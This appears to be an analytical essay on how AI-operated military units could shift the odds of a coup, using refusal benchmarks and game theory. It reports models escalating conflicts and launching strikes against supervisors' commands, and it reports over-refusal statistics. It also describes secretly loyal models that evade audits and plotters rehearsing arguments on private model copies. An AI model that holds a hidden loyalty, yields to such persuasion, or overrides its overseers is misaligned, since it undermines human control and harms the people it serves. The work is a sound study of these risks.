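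Current models help with many requests to take power from others. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, 12 from American developers and 12 from Chinese ones, on 576 requests about gaining or removing power. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power without taking it from anyone, and 14.5% of requests to take power away from someone without gaining any. They refused 23.6% of requests for power grabs, in which the user gains power by taking it from someone else. They refused 41.3% of requests for power grabs against a whole society, which are closest to a coup, and 13.8% of requests for power grabs against an individual.

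Some of this is general caution. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.3% to 35.2% across models, and the models that refused power grabs more often also tended to refuse more of the comparison requests, which had nothing to do with power. But the models did not refuse comparison requests more often when a whole society was involved, so they seem to treat large power grabs as especially serious. The odds that a model would refuse to help with a power grab also roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent, which could matter in an army where AI units receive many of their orders from other AI systems.

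These tests do not closely resemble a coup. Martorell and colleagues sent single messages that openly asked for help, and they switched off the models' ability to reason before answering. A plotter would more likely issue a series of ordinary-looking orders, such as to guard a bridge and then to close a road near the television station. Forethought warns that some misuse becomes visible only across many sessions, and recommends that developers keep logs and review them for patterns.

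Models also refuse requests that they arguably should accept. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, or that had justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of the time. In 57.5% of cases they discussed the reasons that undermined the rule, but this did not reliably lead them to help. If plotters seized the capital and declared a curfew, such a model might well refuse to help loyal officers evade it, which would benefit the plotters who imposed it.

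Military customers have reasons to want fewer refusals. EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds models for soldiers, had American veterans write 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports that one public model refused 98.2% of them, while another refused about a quarter. The company's researchers argue that military models should never refuse, and show that a developer can remove many refusals from a finished model. A soldier who needs to understand a terrorist tactic has a good case for getting an answer, but a model that never refuses anything also won't refuse to join a coup.

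In principle, developers could train a military model to answer questions about violence while refusing unlawful orders, but there is little evidence on how well that works. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) reviewed earlier research and found hardly any published tests of whether language models follow the law of war. In one exception, Mavi and colleagues gave models unlawful orders to attack targets and measured how often they refused.

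### The case for obedience

Other developers put more emphasis on human control. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported in September 2026, puts human control ahead of a model's capability, autonomy and finishing its task. A model would have to let people shut it down, and would have to abandon a task it could complete only by getting around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

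There is a good argument for this approach when the AI controls weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarizes simulations in which language models made military decisions. In one set, all five models tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly. In another, some of the 12 newer models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. An AI unit that can overrule its commander to stop a coup can also overrule him by mistake, and if a large bloc of units did so, it would look much like a coup.

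Anthropic wants Claude to accept being shut down, but not to carry out every order. Claude can refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent, as a conscientious objector would, but it should not lie, sabotage its work or try to escape to prevent people with the proper authority from pausing it. If AI units behaved this way, plotters who held the controls could switch them off but could not make them storm the parliament. The plotters might try to install a more obedient model, but this could take longer than the hours or days in which most coups are decided. Loyal commanders who held the controls could likewise stop AI units that had joined the plotters.

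Either side would still need the proper authority, which a coup puts in dispute. Anthropic tells Claude that people who have stolen its weights, or who bypass the company's official procedures, are no longer legitimate and that it need not support their control. A military version of this rule would require AI units to recognize when their chain of command had been hijacked. They might get it wrong, and a plotter would have good reason to tell them that the loyal commanders were the hijackers.

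### One answer for every copy

When human soldiers receive an unlawful order, some usually obey while others hesitate or refuse. Copies of one model are more likely to respond the same way. Anthropic tells Claude that its responses are more like policies than individual choices, because many people may send it the same message. If an army's AI units all run one model, that model's response to an order is close to a policy for the whole AI force.

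This makes extreme outcomes more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a randomly chosen model has a 40% chance of refusing to join a coup, which is about the rate at which models refused power grabs against a society. If a thousand human soldiers each had the same chance and decided independently, about 400 would refuse. An AI force that ran a single model would refuse or comply as a whole, with about a 40% chance of refusing.

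A plotter could also improve his odds by rehearsing on a private copy of the model. A colonel who refuses to join a coup may report him, but he can try different justifications on the private copy until one works, and the same justification will probably work on the copies in the field. Forethought raises a similar possibility, in which military leaders use AI to craft arguments that persuade AI systems to support their coup. Keeping the model on secure systems that record every conversation would make rehearsals riskier. A government could also run its own rehearsals, and if it published results showing that the model refused, plotters would have less reason to count on the AI units.

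Refusal by every AI unit is also dangerous. A government that had replaced most of its soldiers with AI units might find that none of them would defend it, because plotters had convinced the model that the government was acting illegally.

### Finding a secret loyalty

A hidden loyalty would defeat most tests of refusal, because the model would refuse everyone except the person it served. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models with such a loyalty. The models, small by current standards, behaved normally in most conversations but favored a particular politician in certain circumstances. Auditors who questioned them from outside, without knowing whom the models served, failed to detect the loyalty with any of the five standard methods.

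Knowing the politician's name helped the auditors. When they asked the three main models directly about their loyalty to him, between 10% and 17% of the answers revealed it. Even these low rates could be useful, because an auditor can ask many times and the number of people who could plausibly lead a coup is limited. A defense ministry could check for loyalty to the president, the senior generals and the heads of its suppliers. However, at most 3% of answers revealed the loyalty in versions whose training mixed the harmful examples with a much larger amount of ordinary data.

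Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor picked out harmful examples even when they made up a small share of the data, although it raised more false alarms as the share fell. The auditor needs access to that data, which a military may not get from its supplier. Forethought wants outside auditors to see the training data, the inside of the model, and the code and records behind it. It also warns that nobody else may have the expertise to check a company's work if that company is far ahead of the rest.

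### Buying from several providers

Forethought proposes that militaries develop their AI with systems from several independent companies, so that a secret loyalty in one company's systems cannot spread through the whole force. It also proposes command structures in which no single person controls enough AI units to stage a coup.

If every AI unit runs the same model, and that model has a 40% chance of refusing, the chance that they all join the coup is 60%. With five independent models from different companies, each with the same chance of refusing, it falls to about 8%. The chance that every unit refuses also falls, from 40% to about 1%, so the usual result is a divided AI force. In practice, the protection against every unit joining would be smaller, because developers train their models in similar ways and an argument that persuades one model may persuade others.

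Buying from several companies is less clearly helpful against secret loyalties. Suppose each company has an independent 5% chance of supplying a disloyal model. An army that buys from one company has a 5% chance that all its AI units are disloyal. If it buys equally from five, the chance that all are disloyal almost disappears, but the chance that at least a fifth are disloyal rises to about 23%. Buying from five is safer if a plotter needs most of the AI units. If he needs only a tenth of them while the rest do nothing, as Davidson suggested might be enough, buying from five gives him a better chance of success. How many units he needs depends partly on whether the others would fight them, and AI designed only to refuse would not.

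## How large must an AI bloc be before it can do without the human units?

The number of AI units a plotter needs depends on what the human units do, and a simple model can show how. In the model, one AI bloc holds a share *w* of the armed force's total effective force, and many small human units, each deciding for itself, hold the remaining 1 − *w*. A coup succeeds if the units backing it hold at least a share *q* of the effective force, called the coup threshold. Nobody has measured *w* or *q* for a real army, so the values used here are illustrations.

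### What each side can do alone

Three comparisons between these quantities matter:

- If *w* is at least *q*, the AI bloc can carry out a coup alone, and its controller can bypass the human units.
- If *w* is below *q*, the human units have a veto over a coup led by the AI bloc, because they can block it by all staying out.
- If 1 − *w* is below *q*, the human units cannot carry out a coup of their own without the AI bloc, so its controller has a veto over theirs.

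The gap between what the AI bloc can do and what the human units can do depends on the threshold:

| Coup threshold *q* | AI bloc can act alone if *w* is | Human units can act alone if *w* is | Between those values |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 0.3 or more | 0.7 or less | Either side can act alone |
| **0.5** | 0.5 or more | 0.5 or less | There is no gap |
| **0.7** | 0.7 or more | 0.3 or less | Each side needs the other |

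A high threshold gives small groups a veto. In the early 2000s the United States had about 18% of the votes at the International Monetary Fund, where important decisions needed 85%, so it could block them. Leech (2002) points out in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* that the United States could not pass its own proposals alone, so its veto did not amount to control. If a coup needed the backing of 85% of an army's effective force, human units with a fifth of that force could block it.

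If a coup needs only a small share of the armed forces to succeed, units cannot stop it by staying out. Game theorists usually assume a threshold of at least half, because otherwise two opposed sides could both win, which is impossible when each is trying to take over the same government. A threshold below half therefore makes sense only for a coup in which much of the army stays out of the way.

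The human units' veto also becomes harder to use long before the AI bloc reaches the threshold *q*. Suppose *q* is 0.5. If the AI bloc has 0.2 of the effective force, its controller needs another 0.3 from the human units, or 38% of their force. If it has 0.4, he needs only 0.1, or 17% of their force. The human units can then block him only if more than 83% of their force stays out, which requires near unanimity among officers who may be unable to talk to one another.

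### How often the bloc decides the outcome

Game theorists have a standard way to measure how much power a large player has among small ones. *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) developed it for legislatures and applied it to several, including the United States Congress. If the members of a committee join one side of a vote one at a time, exactly one of them turns it from a losing side into a winning one. A member's power, called its Shapley value, is the share of all possible orders in which that member does this.

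In one example, an AI bloc has 40% of the effective force, six human brigades have 10% each, and a coup needs half. The units join one at a time, and the bloc is equally likely to join in any of the seven positions. If it joins first, its 40% is not enough. If it joins second, third, fourth or fifth, between one and four brigades are already in, and the bloc brings the total to at least 50%. If it joins sixth or seventh, the brigades have already reached 50% without it. The bloc is therefore decisive in four of the seven positions, which gives it 57% of the power. Each brigade has about 7%, less than its 10% share of the force.

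Dividing the same human force into smaller units gives the bloc more power. With sixty human units of 1% each, the bloc is decisive in 40 positions out of 61, or 66%. Milnor and Shapley (1978), in *Values of Large Games II*, studied the limiting case, in which a few major players face infinitely many minor ones. They called such games "oceanic" and the minor players an "ocean", to suggest that these players lack any order or cohesion.

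In the limiting case, the human units join gradually, so their backing grows from 0 to 1 − *w*, and the AI bloc joins at a random moment along the way. With a threshold of one half, the bloc is decisive if the human backing at that moment is at least 1/2 − *w* but below 1/2. That range has width *w*, and the human backing is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width 1 − *w*, so the bloc's power is *w*/(1 − *w*).

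Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues (2025), in *Pool Formation in Oceanic Games*, prove the same result while studying how cryptocurrency owners who pool their holdings might share rewards. Their proof also covers thresholds other than one half. The formula holds whenever the large player cannot win alone and the small players together are more than large enough to win without it.

| AI bloc's share *w* | Bloc's power, *w*/(1 − *w*) | Share of the human force its controller still needs |
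|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 0.11 | 44% |
| **0.2** | 0.25 | 38% |
| **0.3** | 0.43 | 29% |
| **0.4** | 0.67 | 17% |
| **0.45** | 0.82 | 9% |
| **0.5** | 1 | None |

The AI bloc has more power than its size suggests only because the human units act independently of one another. If human units with 0.6 of the force acted as one, they would have a majority by themselves, and an AI bloc with the other 0.4 would have no power. Real brigades are somewhere between an ocean of independent units and a single bloc, because they share a chain of command and their officers know one another. A plotter who cut communications between them would make them more independent.

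The formula also assumes that the AI bloc is equally likely to join at any point. Hart's *Values of Mixed Games* shows that games combining an ocean with large players generally have infinitely many values, depending on where the large players are placed among the small ones. A plotter who already controls the AI bloc would start with it, and a bloc that always joins first is decisive only if it can win alone. For such a coup, the share of the human force the plotter still needs is a better guide than the bloc's Shapley value. The Shapley value fits a coup that human officers begin before the person who controls the AI units has chosen a side.

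### If human units decided independently

Lionel Penrose proposed a different measure of voting power in 1946. *L S Penrose's limit theorem* (Lindner and Machover, 2003) restates a voter's power as the probability that his vote tips the balance when every other voter independently votes yes or no with equal probability. Penrose allowed for blocs but not for abstentions.

On this measure even a small AI bloc is very powerful. Suppose it has 20% of the force and eighty human units have 1% each. If each human unit in effect flips a coin, about forty will back the coup. The bloc decides the outcome whenever that number is between thirty and fifty, which happens about 97% of the time. A bloc with only 10% of the force, among ninety human units of 1%, would decide the outcome about 71% of the time.

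Individual human units lose nearly all their influence. In an army of one hundred equal human units, each would decide the outcome about 8% of the time. Once a single AI bloc has replaced twenty of them, each remaining unit would do so only about 0.7% of the time, even though its own strength hasn't changed.

The Shapley value and Penrose's measure differ because they make different assumptions about how likely the human units are to join a coup. *Asymptotic Values of Vector Measure Games* (Neyman and Smorodinsky 2004) gives a second formula for the Shapley value, in which every player has the same probability of joining, and one averages over all probabilities from 0 to 1. In an army, that would mean the human units share a probability of joining that nobody knows in advance, so almost none of them might back the coup, or almost all. Penrose's method assumes that individual choices cancel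 out and leave the army evenly divided, so a modest bloc can nearly always decide the outcome.

Leech tested which of the two measures better matched what experts believed about control, using data on 444 large British companies with no majority shareholder. A classic American study had put the threshold for working control at about 20% of the votes, and the London Stock Exchange treated 30% as a controlling stake. The Shapley value was usually far too low. In the 30 companies whose largest shareholder held between 30% and 40%, it never rose much above 0.6. The Banzhaf index, a version of Penrose's measure, was above 0.95 in at least 11 of the 30.

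Leech also found that a second large shareholder makes a great difference to the largest one's power. The largest shareholder in the insurer Sun Life had 22% of the votes and the next largest had 3.5%. The largest had at least 98% of the power by the Banzhaf index, but 28% by the Shapley value. At another company, Liberty, the two largest shareholders each had a little under 23% of the votes, and each had only 20% to 23% of the power by the Banzhaf index.

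Penrose's figures probably greatly overstate an AI bloc's power in a coup, because officers, unlike small shareholders, try to end up on the same side as one another. If human units chose sides independently, an AI bloc with 20% to 30% of the force might come close to controlling the outcome. But if officers all followed one another perfectly, the human force would end up entirely for or against the coup, and an AI bloc with less than half of the total force could not change the outcome.

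Another reason to keep the Shapley value is that it assumes the winners bargain over how to divide a fixed prize, and successful plotters have ministries and military commands to divide. The sociologist James Coleman objected to this assumption on the grounds that most votes settle a course of action and leave nothing to divide. If an AI bloc with 40% of the force has a Shapley value of two thirds, its controller might be able to demand about two thirds of the posts.

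### When the AI units are divided

In an army with two rival AI blocs, a small human group can be a swing faction with as much power as either bloc. Suppose one bloc obeys the president and the other obeys the general staff. Each has 45% of the effective force, a united group of human units has the remaining 10%, and the winning side needs a majority. No group has a majority alone, but any two do, so the second group to join a side is decisive. The three groups could join in six different orders, and each group is second in two of them, so each has a third of the power.

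If the two AI blocs instead have 51% and 39%, the larger one has a majority by itself, so the human group has no power, although its share is still 10%. A united human group decides between two AI blocs only if it is larger than the gap between them. The gap is zero in the first case and 12 points in the second. A government that wanted its human officers to keep the deciding role would have to watch the balance between the AI blocs as well as the number of human units.

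By this arithmetic, even a human group of 2% would have a third of the power if two AI blocs had 49% each. A 51% majority always wins a vote against 49%, but such a small advantage does little to decide a fight, and evenly matched blocs might keep fighting. Civil war is a real risk when an army splits. According to Inkstick's *Civil Workshopping Part II*, the political scientist Theodore McLauchlin found that splintering armies caused 11.2% of armed takeovers, while coups made up just over 13%.

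The human units can be the swing faction only if they are united and the AI units are divided. Splitting the AI units into several blocs is not always enough. With three AI blocs of 30% each, any two have 60%, so a human group of 10% has no power. Five blocs of 18% have the same effect, because any three have 54%. An army that bought its AI from several companies, as Forethought proposes, could therefore have several AI blocs and human officers who still had no power over the outcome.

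That would require the people who control different AI blocs to ally with one another. Kiayias and colleagues, who study pools of cryptocurrency owners, give a weak reason to doubt that they would. In the stable outcomes their paper constructs, each large player teams up only with small players, partly because two large players in one pool would have to share power. The result does not carry over directly, since many pools can earn rewards at once but only one side can take the government. In their setting, an outcome where everyone joins a single pool is also stable, much as a whole army might side with the winner.

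The second condition, unity, is easy to miss from the Shapley value alone. Suppose the two AI blocs still hold 45% each, but the human 10% is now made up of a great many tiny, independent units. A formula from Kiayias and colleagues for two large players then gives each bloc a quarter of the power. That leaves half for the human units, compared with a third when they were united, so they seem to lose power by uniting.

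Uniting gives the human units something more useful, the ability to choose which AI bloc wins. When they are separate, either AI bloc needs only half of them to reach a majority, and its controller can approach them one at a time with promises or threats. Some may join one bloc and some the other. Their combined Shapley value is high because one of them often completes a majority, but only an officer who could speak for the whole 10% could use that combined power to protect the government.

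### Standing aside and resisting

In the model so far, a unit that stays out of a coup counts against it as much as a unit that fights it. But if AI units can carry out the coup on their own, the plotters have to outweigh only the units that resist.

Suppose an AI bloc with 0.3 of the effective force begins a coup, and no human units join it. The human units have the other 0.7, but if 60% of that force stands aside, only 0.28 is left to resist. The bloc is then slightly stronger than its opponents, even though every human officer has refused to take part. Whether the coup is blocked therefore depends on how much of the human force actively resists.

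The human units can match the bloc if a share *w*/(1 − *w*) of their force resists, which is the same expression as the bloc's Shapley value at a threshold of one half. To match a bloc of 0.1, 11% of the human force must resist. The share rises to 25% for a bloc of 0.2, 43% for 0.3, and two thirds for 0.4. The same calculation applies to Davidson's example, in which a tenth of the army might be enough for a coup. At even odds, a bloc of 0.1 would win only if almost nine tenths of the human force stood aside.

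Resistance becomes harder still if a few human units join the coup. If a tenth of the human force joined the AI bloc of 0.3, half stood aside and the rest resisted, 0.37 of the total force would support the coup and 0.28 would resist it. A unit that switches from resisting to joining shifts the balance twice as far as one that switches from resisting to standing aside, because it strengthens the coup as well as weakening the resistance.

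A coup may also need more or less force than its opponents have. Lindner and Machover mention a voting rule for people who may abstain, under which a bill passes if the votes for it are at least a set multiple of the votes against. A coup could work in a similar way, with the multiple depending on whether the places that matter are easier to attack or defend. If the plotters needed twice the force of those who resisted, a bloc of 0.3 would fail once more than 0.15 resisted, which is just over a fifth of the human force. If the plotters already held the ministries and the loyal units had to retake them, the plotters would have the advantage.

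### What counts as force

The model treats a coup as a vote with known weights and a known threshold, but in a real coup neither is known. *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) attributes a unit's weight to its arms, its place in the chain of command and how close it is to the seat of power, and gives no weight to numbers alone. Replacing 30% of an army's soldiers with AI units would therefore not necessarily give those units 30% of the weight.

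Proximity to the capital can by itself change the result. Suppose an army has one hundred equally armed units, and ten of them are AI units controlled by one person, giving him 10% of the national force. If only twelve units are within a few hours of the capital, eight of them his, and the coup is over before any others arrive, he controls two thirds of the force that matters. If the government had stationed all ten of his units at a distant border, his share would have been close to zero. His national share is 10% in both cases, so a defense ministry that tracked only that figure would miss the difference.

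Capozza's claim about numbers needs care when applied to machines. A thousand unarmed civilians add no weapons to a coup, but a thousand armed robots do, so the number of AI units will usually matter because of the weapons they carry. Command also matters, because a unit that has no orders and cannot receive any adds little to either side, whether people or AI operate it.

Capozza's model implies that the record of past coups, about half of which succeed, is a poor basis for estimating the threshold. Plotters choose when to act, and they act as soon as their chances justify the risk of hanging. The success rate therefore reflects how much risk plotters will accept for the prize, rather than how strong the governments they attack are. Capozza adds that plotters with the least firepower succeed most often. If so, a high success rate in one group of plotters would not show that the group had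 more force than others, or that it needed less.

An intruder who took over AI units while in another country would have little reason to fear execution. If Capozza is right about how plotters decide, such a person might attempt a coup with a much smaller bloc than a general would, and would fail more often. Governments would then see more attempts even if the bloc size needed to succeed stayed the same.

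If the threshold is unknown, keeping an AI bloc just below half also doesn't make it safe. The risk jumps at one half only if *q* is assumed to be 0.5. Suppose instead that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.6. The chance that a bloc is large enough to bypass the human units is then 20% for a bloc of 0.2, 40% for 0.3, and 80% for 0.5. This range is invented, but with any wide range the risk grows steadily as AI units replace human ones.

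A coup may also have more than one threshold. Neyman and Smorodinsky discuss games in which a side must win two separate weighted votes, as a bill must pass both houses of the United States Congress. Plotters might similarly need half of an army's firepower and half of its ability to occupy buildings and control crowds. An AI bloc made up mostly of armed drones could have 60% of the firepower but only 10% of that ability. It would meet only the first threshold, so the human units would keep their veto until machines could also occupy buildings and control crowds.

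## Would human officers join, stand aside or resist?

Human officers can hold enough force to stop a coup and still not use it. Whether they join, stand aside or resist depends partly on what each expects the others to do, and a large bloc of AI-operated units that has openly taken a side changes those expectations. If the bloc backs the coup, it can win over undecided officers even if it is far too small to succeed without them.

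### How officers guess what others will do

The earlier game between units A and B had two stable outcomes, and its payoffs did not determine which would occur. One way to choose between such outcomes is to use a global game, a coordination game in which each player has slightly different private information about something that matters to all of them, such as how weak the government is. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced global games in 1993 with an example about two investors, which works equally well with two officers. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains the example in detail.

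Suppose two officers must each decide whether to join a coup. Standing aside is worth 0. Joining is worth *θ* if the other officer also joins and *θ* − 1 if he doesn't, where *θ* measures how weak the government is. If *θ* is above 1, each officer should join whatever the other does, and if it is below 0, neither should. Between 0 and 1, there are two stable outcomes, one where both join and one where both stand aside. If the officers know *θ* exactly, the theory does not determine which will occur.

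Now suppose each officer has only his own estimate of *θ*, which is slightly wrong. An officer whose estimate is 0 would gain nothing from joining even if the other were certain to join. He also thinks there is an even chance that the other's estimate is below 0, in which case the other will stand aside, so he stands aside. An officer whose estimate is slightly above 0 can work this out and has little reason to join either. The same reasoning applies to slightly higher estimates. Similar reasoning works down from 1, where joining is safe even alone, and the two meet at one half. Each officer therefore joins if his estimate is above one half and stands aside if it is below, however small the errors are.

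The same cutoff holds with many officers, and Morris and Shin show that an officer can find it without following the chains of reasoning. He can treat every share of the others joining, from none to all, as equally likely, and choose whatever is best on that assumption. Morris and Shin call such beliefs Laplacian, after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who suggested treating unknown possibilities this way. The method works because an officer at the cutoff knows his own estimate but not how it ranks among the others. He might be the most optimistic officer in the army or the least, so the share of officers more willing to join than he is could be anything from none to all.

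### One large player among many small ones

An AI bloc is much larger than any one human unit. *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) examines the effect of one large trader on currency markets, where the financier George Soros had a reputation for starting crises. In the model, traders can bet that a government will have to abandon a fixed exchange rate. The rate collapses if they bet enough money against it, and the amount needed depends on the strength of the economy. Each trader pays a cost to bet against the rate and profits only if it collapses. One trader controls a large share of the money, and many small traders control the rest.

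Corsetti and colleagues give formulas for the case in which the small traders' private information is very precise. Suppose that a trader needs even odds to attack and that the large trader has 20% of the money:

| What the large trader does | Attack succeeds if it needs no more than |
|---|---|
| **There is no large trader** | 50% of the money |
| **Moves at the same time as the others, with worse information** | 50% |
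| **Moves at the same time, with better information** | 60% |
| **Visibly attacks first, with worse information** | 60% |
| **Visibly holds back, with worse information** | 40% |
| **Visibly attacks first, with much better information** | 100% |

In this example, a large trader with worse information than the others has no effect if nobody sees its move in time. If the small traders see it attack, they will join attacks on stronger currencies, and if they see it hold back, they will attack only weaker ones. The large trader therefore prefers to go first to influence the small traders, who prefer to wait because they lose nothing by waiting and learn what it does. A plotter with a bloc of AI-operated units likewise has reason to move early and visibly, to influence what human officers do.

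In the extreme case in the last row of the table, the large trader is so much better informed than the small ones that they ignore their own information and follow it, whatever its size. An AI bloc with drones over the capital and access to military networks might predict more accurately than any colonel how many units would resist. Officers who believed this might follow even a small bloc.

However, the large trader's attack is informative only because the trader loses money if it fails. A general who sends his AI units into the capital risks execution, so officers could infer that he expects to win. They should infer much less from an attack by an intruder in another country, who has little to lose.

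### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to the model of the AI bloc and the human units. Suppose the coup threshold *q* is 0.6 and an AI bloc with a share *w* of the effective force has openly committed to the coup. An undecided officer treats every possible share of the other human units joining as equally likely. The coup succeeds if the human units, which make up 1 − *w* of the force, supply at least the remaining *q* − *w*. The officer therefore puts the chance of success at (1 − *q*)/(1 − *w*).

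If the AI bloc is known to be loyal to the government instead, the human units must supply all of *q*. The chance is then 1 − *q*/(1 − *w*), or zero if that is negative.

| AI bloc's share *w* | Coup's chance if the bloc has joined it | Coup's chance if the bloc is loyal |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 40% | 40% |
| **0.1** | 44% | 33% |
| **0.2** | 50% | 25% |
| **0.3** | 57% | 14% |
| **0.4** | 67% | 0 |
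| **0.5** | 80% | 0 |
| **0.6** | 100% | 0 |

An officer who needs even odds of success joins the coup once the bloc reaches 0.2, although the bloc could not bypass the human units until it reached 0.6. Between those values, the human units could still block the coup together, but in practice they would fail to because each officer expects too many of the others to give way.

The percentages are the beliefs of an officer on the borderline, not forecasts of how often coups would succeed. If every officer needed even odds, nearly all would stay out when the bloc was slightly less than 20% of the force, and nearly all would join when it was slightly more. Growth from 19% to 21% could therefore turn a coup with no hope of success into one that was almost certain to succeed. Real officers would differ in the odds they needed, which would make the change more gradual. The officers of unit B, who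 preferred the government, needed a better than 60% chance of success, so they would join only if the bloc had more than a third of the force. If they needed 75%, they would hold out until it had about 47%.

The result also depends on the threshold, *q*. Officers who need even odds would join only if the bloc's share is at least 2*q* − 1, which is 0.4 if *q* is 0.7 and 0.6 if *q* is 0.8. If *q* is 0.5, they would join without any AI bloc.

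A loyal bloc has the opposite effect. Corsetti and colleagues note that a large investor who would lose from a devaluation makes attacks on a currency less likely, though that investor might still join an attack if it seemed likely to succeed. In the example, a loyal bloc of 0.2 cuts a borderline officer's estimate of the coup's chances from 40% to 25%. At 0.4, the plotters would need every human unit, and the estimate falls to zero. The same bloc would be dangerous if the president who commanded it were planning a coup.

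Officers may not know which side the bloc is on. If a bloc of 0.2 is equally likely to be on either side, the coup's chance is 37.5%, slightly lower than with no bloc. With a bloc of 0.4, an officer who needs even odds to join must be at least 75% sure that the bloc has joined the coup. A plotter therefore gains from making his control of the AI units obvious, and the government gains from casting doubt on it.

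### Standing aside or resisting

If the AI units can carry out the coup themselves, officers who want to stop it have to resist as well as refuse to join. Resistance is also a coordination problem, because an officer who resists alone is likely to lose.

Suppose that no human unit joins the bloc and that the stronger side wins. As calculated earlier, the human units can match a bloc that holds a share *w* of the total force if *w*/(1 − *w*) of their own force resists. An officer who considers every level of resistance equally likely would give the resistance an 89% chance of winning against a bloc with 10% of the total force, 75% against one with 20%, 57% against one with 30% and 33% against one with 40%.

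An officer who needs even odds of success would therefore resist a bloc of up to a third of the force, while one who needs a three-in-four chance would give up once the bloc reached a fifth. Many officers would probably want better than even odds, since resisting a coup that succeeds can be fatal and standing aside is usually much safer. An AI bloc with a fifth of the force might then take power without a single officer joining it, because the officers who opposed it didn't trust one another to fight.

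### Do people behave as the theory predicts?

Most tests of global games have taken place in laboratories, with small sums of money at stake. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) found that participants responded to changes in the payoffs as the theory predicts. But they behaved almost the same way when everyone had the same information, even though the theory relies on private information to predict a single outcome.

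Arikawa, Suzuki-Löffelholz and Taketa (2005), in *Experimental Analysis on the Role of A Large Speculator in Currency Crises*, tested the large-player result on 70 participants in Tokyo, most of them economics undergraduates. Each participant chose between taking a sure payment and attacking a currency. Attacking paid three times as much if enough others attacked and nothing otherwise. In some rounds ten people had one unit of attack each, and in others four people had one unit each and a fifth had six. Everyone moved at the same time, so the small participants could not see the large one's choice.

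When a large participant was present, the odds that a small participant with the same private information would attack roughly tripled. The large participants were even more aggressive. But the large participant held six of the ten units, so its attack alone was enough to succeed in more than half of the situations. Much of the effect may therefore have come from small participants who thought the large one could win without them, rather than from changed expectations about other small participants. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about an AI bloc with only a fifth of the force.

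In another experiment, Cheung and Friedman also found that a large player made attacks more likely to succeed, but giving it more money or better information did not significantly increase its influence. That conflicts with the prediction that small players will blindly follow a well-informed leader. The result might mean that officers would react to the existence of an AI bloc without paying much attention to its exact size.

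The equal-likelihood assumption behind the worked example does fairly well in an experiment. *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games* (Heinemann, 2024) compared this shortcut with the full theory in games where the players differed from one another, so the two made different predictions. The shortcut predicted individual choices better.

Real coups provide a less controlled test. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) fits a global game to data on about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. It has no direct measure of how many people took part in each coup attempt, so it treats attempts labeled popular as strong and those labeled conspiracies as weak. Of 82 strong attempts, 71 succeeded, compared with none of 198 weak ones. This fits the idea that participation decides coups, but the labels may exaggerate its effect, because observers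 are more likely to call a plot a conspiracy if it failed before anyone else could join.

The model also estimates how well potential participants can judge a government's strength. In most versions, the typical error in a person's private information was about 1.75 times the typical variation in strength that the model left unexplained. The equal-likelihood shortcut is exact only if private information is very precise. Officers with information this poor would rely more on the government's general reputation, so a government that everyone believed to be solid would be safer than the worked example implies.

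### What officers can see

In the worked example, officers know how large the AI bloc is and which side it has taken. In a real coup, they would have to infer both from what they could see and hear. They could easily see armed robots around the parliament, but would struggle to tell which side the AI units still in their depots were on.

A secretly loyal bloc can't influence anyone's expectations until it acts, so its controller has to give up secrecy at some point if he wants human officers to follow. Corsetti and colleagues mention that large traders have a reason to build up their positions quietly and announce them only once complete. A plotter might likewise hide his control of the AI units until he could reveal it all at once.

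AI units could leave human officers very little time to coordinate a response. A plotter with human troops has to wake them, brief them and hope that none of them warns the government. AI units could receive one order and start moving within minutes, before loyal officers had spoken to one another. Those officers would then face a large bloc that had already committed itself, which is when such a bloc has the most influence.

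Cutting communications could help or hurt a plotter, depending on the size of his bloc. Officers who hear nothing from one another may assume that any share of the others, from none to all, is equally likely to join. In the worked example, if the bloc makes up 30% of the force, that assumption is enough to bring in officers who would join only if the coup had at least an even chance of success. The plotter would therefore want silence if most officers privately opposed him. If the bloc makes up only 10%, silence would leave the coup's chance at 44%, too low for these officers, and he would need working channels to persuade them that other units had joined.

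If most of the army opposed the coup, loyal officers would do best to make that opposition public. An announcement would help them for the same reason that a radio broadcast helps plotters. Morris and Shin use the same reasoning to explain why financial markets react strongly when central bankers merely repeat what everyone already knows. Similarly, a loyal general who announced that his division would fight might change the minds even of officers who had never doubted that it would.

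A government's signals can also backfire. In *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, Lukyanov (2025) considers a government that can take a costly step to deter an attack. If potential attackers have poor information, a bolder step helps a strong government but hurts a weak one. If they are well informed, it helps neither. One reason is that people may read a show of force as a "signal of fear". If a president surrounded his palace with AI units, officers might conclude that he had heard of a plot with wide support. Baker and colleagues similarly found that measures to prevent coups tended to go with weaker governments, perhaps because governments at risk are more likely to adopt them.

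Such signals also limit what the worked example can predict. Edmond (2018), in *Non-Laplacian beliefs in a global game with noisy signaling*, shows that when a well-informed government sends imperfect signals, people's beliefs can differ sharply from the equal-likelihood assumption. The example is a better fit for the first hour of a coup, when officers know little, than for the second day, after both sides have had many chances to influence them.

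### When every officer asks the same AI

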